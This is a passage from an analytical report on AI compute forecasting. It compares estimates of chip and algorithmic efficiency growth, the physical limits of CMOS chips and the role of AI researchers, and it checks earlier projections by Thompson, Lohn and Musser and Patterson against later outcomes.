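| Performance per dollar, chips sold 2023–2025 | 1.49× | 1.36–1.66× |

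The first three rows come from Pilz and colleagues, who think speed rose faster in leading supercomputers because their owners buy the best chips. The fourth comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

The last row, from Epoch AI, is weak evidence about the next twenty years because it covers only 12 quarters, and most of the growth in performance per dollar came after mid-2024, with the move to Blackwell chips. Epoch AI divides the peak performance of all the chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid, after adjusting for inflation and for differences between number formats. Price cuts also contributed to the growth. The H100's estimated price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, which after inflation gave buyers about 25% more performance per dollar from the same chip.

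### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers often measure algorithmic progress by comparing released models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge. From comparisons like this, Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves 2× to 5× a year. But few developers publish their compute, so many estimates depend on a handful of models.

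The usual figure of 3× a year comes from a 2024 analysis of hundreds of language models by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. Epoch AI gives it a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the range at 2× to 6×. Later estimates are mostly higher. In 2025, Ho and colleagues got about 6× with their main method, which puts models and tests on a single scale. When they compared individual models directly, they found gains from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×, but they called this method quite unreliable. The Epoch AI survey gives a guess of 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, when training after the initial stage is included.

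Two sets of experiments suggest lower rates. Gundlach and colleagues removed or replaced individual parts of a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most changes made since 2017 reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. They combined these results with their measurements of scaling and with published estimates. For training runs of the size typical of 2023, they could account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1× a year.

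On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes: the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and the better balance between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. Both save more compute at larger scales. For runs of $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total gain since 2012 might be only 20-fold, or about 1.3× a year, which is roughly how fast chips' energy efficiency has grown.

This makes the figure of 3× a year hard to interpret, because the largest training runs were growing rapidly throughout the period. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but no more efficient relative to ordinary transformers. Part of the measured progress might therefore stop if training runs stopped growing. But the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and the 2023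 figure is an extrapolation across several powers of ten.

In the second set of experiments, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* took a public model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained many combinations of them, using up to $10^{19}$ FLOP. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and six years of better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Using the newest recipe and the newest data together cut it about 15-fold, or 1.57× a year, which is less than the 44-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues also found that combined improvements saved less than the product of their individual savings, 7.9-fold instead of 21.7-fold.

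The study gives several reasons why its rate is so low. Some changes help only in large models, and the study left out synthetic data and new tokenisers. It also leaves out much of the benefit of model research, because many improvements didn't save compute but kept very large runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Filtering data may also help large models less, since they have enough capacity to learn from text of mixed quality.

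### Cheaper answers and cheaper training

Prices for using AI models have fallen faster than training efficiency has risen, by most estimates. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Lu cites a case in which the cost of matching GPT-3.5 on one benchmark fell more than 280-fold in two years.

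That is equivalent to about 4.1 doublings a year. At that rate, Lu's equation would give 3.2 years to reach the target. In an older estimate, based on models that classify images, training efficiency doubled every 16 months, which would give 14 years. Lu warns that the two rates are not directly comparable.

A price can fall because sellers accept lower profits, because chips get cheaper, or because a smaller model can now do the same work. The smaller model may have used more training compute than the larger one. Developers often train a small model on far more text than the Chinchilla law recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast study, they may use up to 100 times the recommended amount.

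Distillation, in which a large model helps train a small one, causes a different problem. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier model's ability for 3% of its training compute. The 3% figure leaves out the compute used to train the earlier model. A developer trying to build the best model in the world has no better model to distill.

Careful price-based estimates of efficiency gains are close to 3× a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses one that covers only open models, to reduce the effect of profit margins, and removes the effect of cheaper hardware. It implies that the compute needed to answer questions at a fixed level of accuracy fell about 3.2× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online post revised in February 2026, compares a similar price-based estimate with the 3× figure for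 training and a guess of 4× by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and notes how closely they agree. But the price-based figure measures the cost of running a model, so it is weak support for a rate of progress in training.

### If only chips or only algorithms stop improving

Suppose the cluster's power stays fixed, operations per joule grow 1.34× a year and algorithms improve 3× a year. Together they improve efficiency about 4× a year, so $\gamma$ is 2.0. Lu's target then takes the following times:

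| What keeps improving | $\gamma$ | Time to the target | Improvement needed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms | 2.0 | 6 years | chips 6-fold, algorithms 740-fold |
| Algorithms only | 1.58 | 7 years | algorithms 3,400-fold |
| Chips only | 0.42 | 23 years | chips 900-fold |
| Neither | 0 | 3,000 years | none |

The delay would be little more than a year if only chips stopped improving, and about 17 years if only algorithms did. Most of the 3,000-year delay from both stopping therefore disappears once either improves, even slowly.

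These times assume that the owner keeps replacing old chips with new ones, so spending would continue even though power did not grow. At the rate for performance per dollar, rather than the rate for energy, the chips-only case would take about 18 years. Any growth in the number of chips would shorten the time in every row.

The algorithmic rate is the larger source of uncertainty:

| Source of the algorithmic rate | Rate a year | Years if chips also improve | Years if chips stop |
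|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast, small models | 1.57× | 10 | 16 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 8 | 10 |
| The 2024 analysis | 3× | 6 | 7 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 4 | 5 |
| Epoch AI survey author's guess | 10× | 3.5 | 4 |

Even the lowest rate in the table reaches the target within two decades. But the table assumes that each rate holds until the target is reached, and the total improvements required are large. The algorithms-only case requires a 3,400-fold gain, almost exactly what Gundlach and colleagues could account for between 2012 and 2023. Researchers would have to repeat that gain in about seven years, without better chips. If algorithms improved at the 1.3× a year that may apply to very small runs, this case would take about 25 years.

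### How much more efficient chips can become

If only chips improve, their efficiency may reach a physical limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how energy-efficient chips could become with CMOS, the transistor technology that nearly all processors use. The estimate includes the energy needed to switch transistors and charge the wires between them, and the energy lost to leaking current.

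For switching alone, the calculation is

$$\text{operations per joule} = \frac{1}{Q_S \times N_T}$$

where $Q_S$ is the heat released each time a transistor switches and $N_T$ is the number of transistors that switch per operation. Physics sets a minimum for the heat released in erasing one bit, and storing a bit reliably probably takes ten to a hundred times that. With $Q_S$ between $3 \times 10^{-20}$ and $10^{-18}$ joules and $N_T$ between 30 and 3,000, the limit falls between $3.3 \times 10^{14}$ and $1.1 \times 10^{18}$ operations per joule. Wires are harder to improve, since the charge they need per centimetre has barely changed in one or two decades.

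Their combined central estimate is $4.7 \times 10^{15}$ operations per joule in 4-bit arithmetic, about 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023. An H100 performs about $1.4 \times 10^{12}$ operations per joule in 16-bit arithmetic, which makes the gap look closer to 3,300-fold. Much of the difference between these two ratios comes from the number format. A multiplier needs roughly 16 times as many transistors for 16-bit numbers as for 4-bit ones, and developers can switch to 4-bit only if training still works at that precision.

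If chips improved 1.34× a year from the H100's level, they would reach their estimated limit, a 200-fold gain, after about 18 years. By then the cluster would have done less than a quarter of the work. Finishing at a constant speed would take another 12 years, so the chips-only case would last 30 years instead of 23. The estimated limit is meant to be accurate only to within a factor of ten. If the true limit were 20-fold, the chips-only case would take about 160 years. The other cases would hardly change, because the six-year case needs chips to improve only sixfold.

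The limit applies to today's kind of chip. Ho and colleagues left out reversible designs, which could in principle recover some of the energy that ordinary transistors lose as heat. Using them would require a substantially different chip.

Better chips may also be hard to use without better algorithms. By the end of the chips-only case, the developer would be training with 3,090 times the compute of the original run. If model research has mostly served to make larger runs possible, as the Dwarkesh Podcast study argues, today's methods might not work at that scale.

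### Whether algorithms could improve without more compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes that algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute. If so, algorithmic progress would slow down with a fixed stock of chips.

Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 by adding up the experiments reported in the papers that introduced them. (He is not the Barnett who co-wrote the Direct Approach.) The original transformer took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP on a single machine with eight GPUs from 2016. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no total compute because they did the same mathematics more efficiently, though some of these needed many chips for a short test.

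Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have made under strict caps on compute. About half would have been possible with no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half under a separate cap of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

A developer with 100,000 H100s would be far above either cap, which suggests that algorithms could keep improving after chips stopped. This evidence is limited, because the count includes only published experiments that succeeded and leaves out much of the later work needed to check that an idea still helps in a large model. It also gives every innovation equal weight, though a few may account for most of the gains. The transformer, probably the most valuable, took very little compute to discover, but Hoffmann and colleagues needed more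 than 400 training runs to work out how to balance model size and data.

The compute used per innovation has also been growing, by about 2.5× a year among innovations that needed a significant amount. Barnett projects a median of about $10^{24}$ FLOP by 2028. Lu's cluster could run about 1,250 projects of that size a year if it did nothing else. If the compute needed per project kept growing at the same rate, the cluster could run only one a year by about 2036. But researchers may have used more compute simply because they had it, and Barnett expects them to use it more sparingly if it became scarce.

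Gundlach and colleagues are more pessimistic. An idea that works best at large scale may look useless in a small experiment, so researchers without enough compute might never discover its value. Conversely, an OpenAI researcher who helped train GPT-4.5, cited by Epoch AI, said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Algorithms would probably keep improving for some years without better chips, but assuming a constant 3× a year seems optimistic.

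### More researchers, including AI

A constant rate of progress also depends on growing research effort. Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency of running models has improved about 2.5× a year, while the staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4× a year. In Tadepalli's model, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1× as efficient. A team of constant size would take longer and longer to achieve each doubling, so its progress would slow.

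AI could supply the missing researchers. Companies already report that AI speeds up their research, but they publish different measures of the speedup. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. This shows how quickly the researchers are adopting agents, but not how much faster the researchers are making discoveries as a result.

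Tadepalli asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating by this route with no additional chips or people. This requires AI to take over research tasks quickly enough that people don't become the bottleneck, and to become efficient enough for a fixed stock of chips to do more and more of the work. For each of these two conditions, Tadepalli calculates a ratio that has to be above 1.

The best estimate for taking over tasks is 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), and for efficiency it is 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations, but Tadepalli says this is not the probability of such an acceleration. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress mattered more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

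The model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training, a serious omission if chips have stopped improving. The Epoch AI survey expects such shortages to be severe and leans against an explosive acceleration, mainly because so much past progress came from training larger models. AI researchers might find it easier to improve training data. The Dwarkesh Podcast study notes that they could test many ways of filtering it and keep whatever worked.

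### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Developers have already had a period of rapid progress without much growth in pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. In late 2024, news reports said that companies were no longer getting enough benefit from larger pre-training runs. The release of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in February 2025, which many people found disappointing, seemed to confirm this, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

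OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4 came out. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Converting this into an annual rate would give $5^{12}$, or about 240 million-fold a year. Comparing two models can be this misleading because the companies may have had different methods, and one may have been ahead.

Models' abilities have been improving faster than before. Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without this kind of reasoning gained 6 points a year. On some science and mathematics tests, the first reasoning models did as well as earlier models would have with about ten times the training compute. Training compute takes about 17 months to grow tenfold if it grows 5× a year.

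Reasoning models use more compute for each answer, and their gains don't count towards a target loss like Lu's. For a target based on abilities, the result depends on when the freeze begins. If methods had stopped improving in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, developers would have had to seek the same gains mainly from larger training runs. If the freeze had come a few months later, they could have used the new method.

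## How earlier projections of this kind turned out

Two similar studies from the early 2020s are old enough to check against what happened next. Each contains a conditional claim, that further progress would be prohibitively expensive if efficiency stayed the same, and a forecast based on it, that progress would slow down or come to depend on better methods. The claim and the forecast need to be judged separately.

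### Error rates on five tests

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues collected 1,058 papers to find out how much compute it had taken to make progress in five areas. They had the most data on ImageNet, a test in which a model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They defined performance as one divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles performance.

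The projections had a theoretical minimum, which was that compute grows at least as the 4th power of performance. Large networks work best with more parameters than training examples, so the two have to grow together. Training compute is proportional to parameters times examples, so it grows as the square of the number of examples. At best, error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so doubling performance takes at least 4 times the examples and 16 times the compute.

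Actual progress had taken much more compute. Across 51 ImageNet models, compute grew as about the 9th power of performance, with a 95% interval for the exponent of 7 to 13.9. At that rate, halving the error takes about 500 times the compute. Thompson and colleagues also added the year to their regression as a stand-in for better methods, and found that three years of algorithmic progress were worth a tenfold increase in compute, or about 2.2× a year.

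They then extended their fitted lines to lower error rates and priced the compute on the hardware of the time:

| Test | Best error in 2020 | Target | FLOP | Cost | CO₂, pounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 11.5% | 5% | $10^{28}$ | $100 billion | $10^{10}$ |
| ImageNet | 11.5% | 1% | $10^{37}$ | $10^{20}$ dollars | $10^{20}$ |
| MS COCO, finding objects in photographs | 46.7% | 30% | $10^{32}$ | $10^{15}$ dollars | $10^{14}$ |
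| SQuAD 1.1, answering questions about a text | 4.6% | 2% | $10^{24}$ | $10 million | $10^{7}$ |
| CoNLL 2003, picking out names in a text | 6.5% | 2% | $10^{52}$ | $10^{35}$ dollars | $10^{35}$ |
| WMT 2014, translating English into French | 54.4% | 30% | $10^{32}$ | $10^{15}$ dollars | $10^{15}$ |

With the 9th power, cutting the ImageNet error from 11.5% to 5% would take about 1,800 times the compute, but the table implies 100,000 times. The larger figure matches the paper's second estimate, of about the 14th power, which rests on only 13 models whose developers had reported their chips and training time.

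Thompson and colleagues wrote that they "do not anticipate that the computational requirements implied by the targets" will be met, because the costs would be prohibitive. They gave the figures to show how much efficiency would have to improve. They forecast that compute would soon limit deep learning, which would then stagnate without far more efficient methods.

### What happened to the targets

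Thompson and colleagues revised the paper in 2022, using 1,527 papers. Three of the tests allow a comparison:

| Test | Best error, 2020 | Best error, 2022 | Target | FLOP for the target, 2020 estimate | FLOP for the target, 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 11.5% | 9.0% | 5% | $10^{28}$ | $10^{26}$ |
| MS COCO | 46.7% | 38.7% | 30% | $10^{32}$ | $10^{23}$ |
| CoNLL 2003 | 6.5% | 5.4% | 2% | $10^{52}$ | $10^{39}$ |

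No model had reached any of these targets or the translation target, and the error for translation had barely changed. The revision switched to a stricter measure for question answering, so its figures for that task can't be compared with the old ones.

Estimates of the required compute fell in two years by a factor of 100 for ImageNet and 10 trillion for CoNLL, only partly because results were already closer to the targets. On MS COCO, reaching an error of 38.7% would take about $10^{27}$ FLOP according to the 2020 line and $10^{22}$ according to the 2022 line. These figures are points on fitted lines, not measurements of particular training runs, but a 100,000-fold gap means that methods had improved a great deal, that the first line was much too steep, or both.

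This comparison stops in 2022. The largest models by then were already text generators, so a failure to reach 5% error on ImageNet since would be weak evidence about the limits of compute. Developers have had enough compute, since Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used five times the amount the revised paper projected for a 5% error.

The price of computing power has also fallen. Both versions of the paper put the cost of $10^{26}$ FLOP at about $1 billion. Performing that much computation takes 8,000 H100s running for a year. If each H100 costs $45,000, including its share of the data centre, and lasts five years, the cost for that year is about $70 million before electricity.

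Some of the targets may be unreachable with any amount of computing power, although a power law without a floor implies that enough computing power would reach them. The translation test scores a model by how closely its wording matches a human translation, and even a professional translator wouldn't get a perfect score. On SQuAD, people have an error rate of about 9% by the measure used in 2020, and the target was 2%.

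The conditional claim is hard to test because methods improved. It was probably right that the more distant targets were unaffordable with the methods of 2020, but its figures were unreliable by many powers of ten. The forecast is hard to refute because it allowed for either better methods or stagnation, and methods did get better. But it was wrong about "soon", because the largest known training runs grew about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 in 2020 and Grok 4 in 2025.

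### New York City's emissions

In a 2021 article for the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Thompson and colleagues wrote that training a model to reach 5% error on ImageNet would cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon as New York City does in a month. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, quoted this in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) as an example of a worrisome extrapolation that did not account for better hardware and algorithms.

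The main evidence was the original transformer of 2017. By 2021, Google could train a model of the same quality with 83 times less energy and 747 times less carbon. A better model design reduced energy use by a factor of 4.2, better chips by 13.7 and a more efficient data centre by 1.4. Choosing a region with cleaner electricity cut carbon by a further factor of about 9. The energy saving works out to about 3× a year over four years, but part of it came from replacing a chip designed for graphics, which a developer can do only once.

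Patterson and colleagues also found a factual mistake. Thompson and colleagues had cited a translation model, Evolved Transformer, as needing more than 2 million GPU-hours and millions of dollars. Those figures were an outside estimate for an automated search for a better design, and they overstated the search's computation 18.7-fold. Training a medium-sized version of the model took 120 hours on a TPU and cost $40. In their revision, Thompson and colleagues replied that the search is part of the initial cost of training. Their reply is fair for the first such model, but it doesn't address the inflated estimate, and later developers can reuse the design without repeating the search.

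The general criticism is less convincing because the 2020 paper stated plainly that its projections assumed current methods and hardware, although the sentence about New York City, read by itself, does not include this condition.

Its emissions figure also looks reasonable for that amount of compute, although its estimate of how much compute the target needed is doubtful. At Colossus 2's power draw, $10^{28}$ FLOP would take about 6 TWh. With the carbon intensity of an average data centre in 2020, that would emit about 2.5 million tonnes of CO₂. The paper estimated 4.5 million tonnes before rounding to a power of ten.

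Patterson and colleagues predicted that the total carbon footprint of training would level off and then shrink before the end of the decade if everyone adopted best practices. AI's share of Google's energy use had stayed between 10% and 15% in the weeks they sampled in 2019, 2020 and 2021. *Counting Carbon* (2023), a survey of 95 models from nine years, likewise found no consistent rise in emissions for individual tasks.

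Later evidence suggests the opposite. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) finds that efforts to cut carbon have failed to curb the growth in training's impacts, and that replacing chips more often increases the impact of manufacturing them. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year from 2019 to 2025, when the first Colossus required 300 MW. Patterson and colleagues put the energy used to train GPT-3 at about 1.3 GWh, which Colossus would use in less than five hours. The decade isn't over, but so far developers have more than offset the savings by training on a much larger scale.

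### A training run that costs as much as the US economy produces

OpenAI found in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5× a year. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, extended this trend and calculated its cost at Google's TPU prices, about $450 per petaflop-day.

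At that price, the largest training run would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023. It would exceed the Apollo programme's yearly budget, scaled to today's economy ($450 billion), in October 2024, and US GDP in June 2026.

Allowing for cheaper compute made little difference. The last date moved to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years. When compute use doubles every 3.4 months and the price of compute halves every four years, the cost still doubles about every 3.7 months.

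Lohn and Musser also considered the supply of chips, estimating that by December 2025 continuing the trend would require a training run that occupied every accelerator in every data centre for three years. This estimate has held up well, as the 20 million H100-equivalents that companies had sold by then would have needed about six years for that run.

They correctly concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and might have broken already. Had it continued, the largest training run would have used nearly $10^{26}$ FLOP by the end of 2021, but the first model above that level, Grok 3, came out in February 2025. By June 2026, the largest run would have used about $5 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP, more than Lu's target needs and about a thousand times the extrapolated record for late 2026. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, tested directly for a slowdown and found that a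 line with a bend fitted the largest runs far better than a straight one.

Lohn and Musser's broader forecast has been less accurate. They expected progress to rely much more on efficiency and specialised applications than on large increases in compute, and advised governments to invest in researchers instead of simply outspending rivals. Growth in compute slowed but remained very fast, and Epoch AI finds that training costs have risen 3.5× a year since 2020. Its *Data on AI Models* attributes most of the growth in compute since 2010 to higher spending.

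Lohn and Musser also thought it improbable that anyone would soon spend as much on a single model as on the search for the Higgs boson. That still seems right for a single training run. At the H100 costs used above, Grok 4's 40,000 accelerator-years come to about $360 million. But according to Epoch AI, total investment in AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, more than twice Lohn and Musser's figure for the Apollo program.

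Their estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, was $3.9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and about $200 million, assuming a model 100 times the size of GPT-3. GPT-4 seems to have used about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and OpenAI put the cost at $100 million, so both estimates were within about a factor of two. The assumed size, 17.5 trillion parameters, was far too large. Lohn later estimated 369 to 520 billion, because Hoffmann and colleagues had since shown that smaller models trained on more text do better.

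*Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock, 2022) cites Lohn and Musser's projection of a training run that would cost more than US economic output in 2026 as a reason to make training more efficient. The paper says that the projection extrapolates current trends, but not that Lohn and Musser expected those trends to break years before then.

### Programming tests and the quadrillion-dollar model

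Lohn's 2023 report contains a rare case in which a projection without better methods can be compared directly with what better methods achieved. OpenAI had published a scaling curve for how often its models solved a set of programming problems. Lohn converted the curve into dollars, assuming that GPT-4 cost $100 million:

| Spending on training | Programs that work |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 64% |
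| $100 million | 74% |
| $1 trillion | 91% |
| more than $1 quadrillion | 94.4% |

Somebody had already reached a record 94.4% by adapting GPT-4, without using a larger model. By Lohn's calculation, this was equivalent to increasing the training budget ten-million-fold. The comparison may understate the gain, because the curve was based on only 23 fairly easy problems, while the record was for the full test, on which unmodified GPT-4 scored 67%. However, the last row is an extrapolation over seven powers of ten, and a slightly different curve could change it enormously.

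Lohn thought the poor returns were making companies reluctant to spend more, and pointed to OpenAI's statement that it was not training GPT-5. But training compute grew about 25-fold from GPT-4 to Grok 4. Lohn had allowed for this, noting that small improvements in a model might be worth their cost.

### How to recognise the same mistakes

Assuming a fixed price of compute is the easiest mistake to spot, though it isn't always serious. It hardly affected Lohn and Musser's dates, because the trend they projected grew much faster than prices fell. It matters much more when the target is a fixed amount of compute, as with Thompson and colleagues, whose $1 billion cost is now something like $70 million. A projection in FLOP or accelerator-years avoids the problem, and one in dollars should at least state the year of its prices. Claims that a cost is "prohibitive" also deserve suspicion, because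 budgets have changed even more than prices.

Projections are less reliable when the target lies far beyond the fitted range. One test is to fit a second kind of curve to the same data and see whether the answer changes much. Thompson and colleagues did this in 2020 with a power law and an exponential, which fitted about equally well. For 5% error on ImageNet, the power law gave $10^{28}$ FLOP and the exponential $10^{36}$. For 1% error, they gave $10^{37}$ and $10^{129}$, a difference of 92 powers of ten, so neither is a usable estimate. Lu's figure also fails this test when the fitted curve includes a floor.

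The third mistake is to attribute a trend across many models to compute alone, as with the steeper of the time-horizon slopes. In their 2022 data, Thompson and colleagues found that ImageNet compute grew as performance to the power of 12.1 when they ignored each model's year, and to the power of 15.5 when they included it. Cutting the error from 9% to 5% takes about 1,200 times the compute by the first figure and 9,000 times by the second. A projection that assumes no improvement needs the second figure, because it comes closer to holding methods fixed. Anyone who starts from the first figure and then allows for better algorithms will count part of their benefit twice.

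Measuring one family of models at different sizes avoids this mixture, but Thompson and colleagues point out that it can also mislead. If the small versions of a design work badly, the design appears to improve very quickly with compute. Their example is NASNet, an image model whose apparent trend implied an error of 6.85% with as much compute as one of the largest vision models used, although the lowest error any model had reached was 9.0%.
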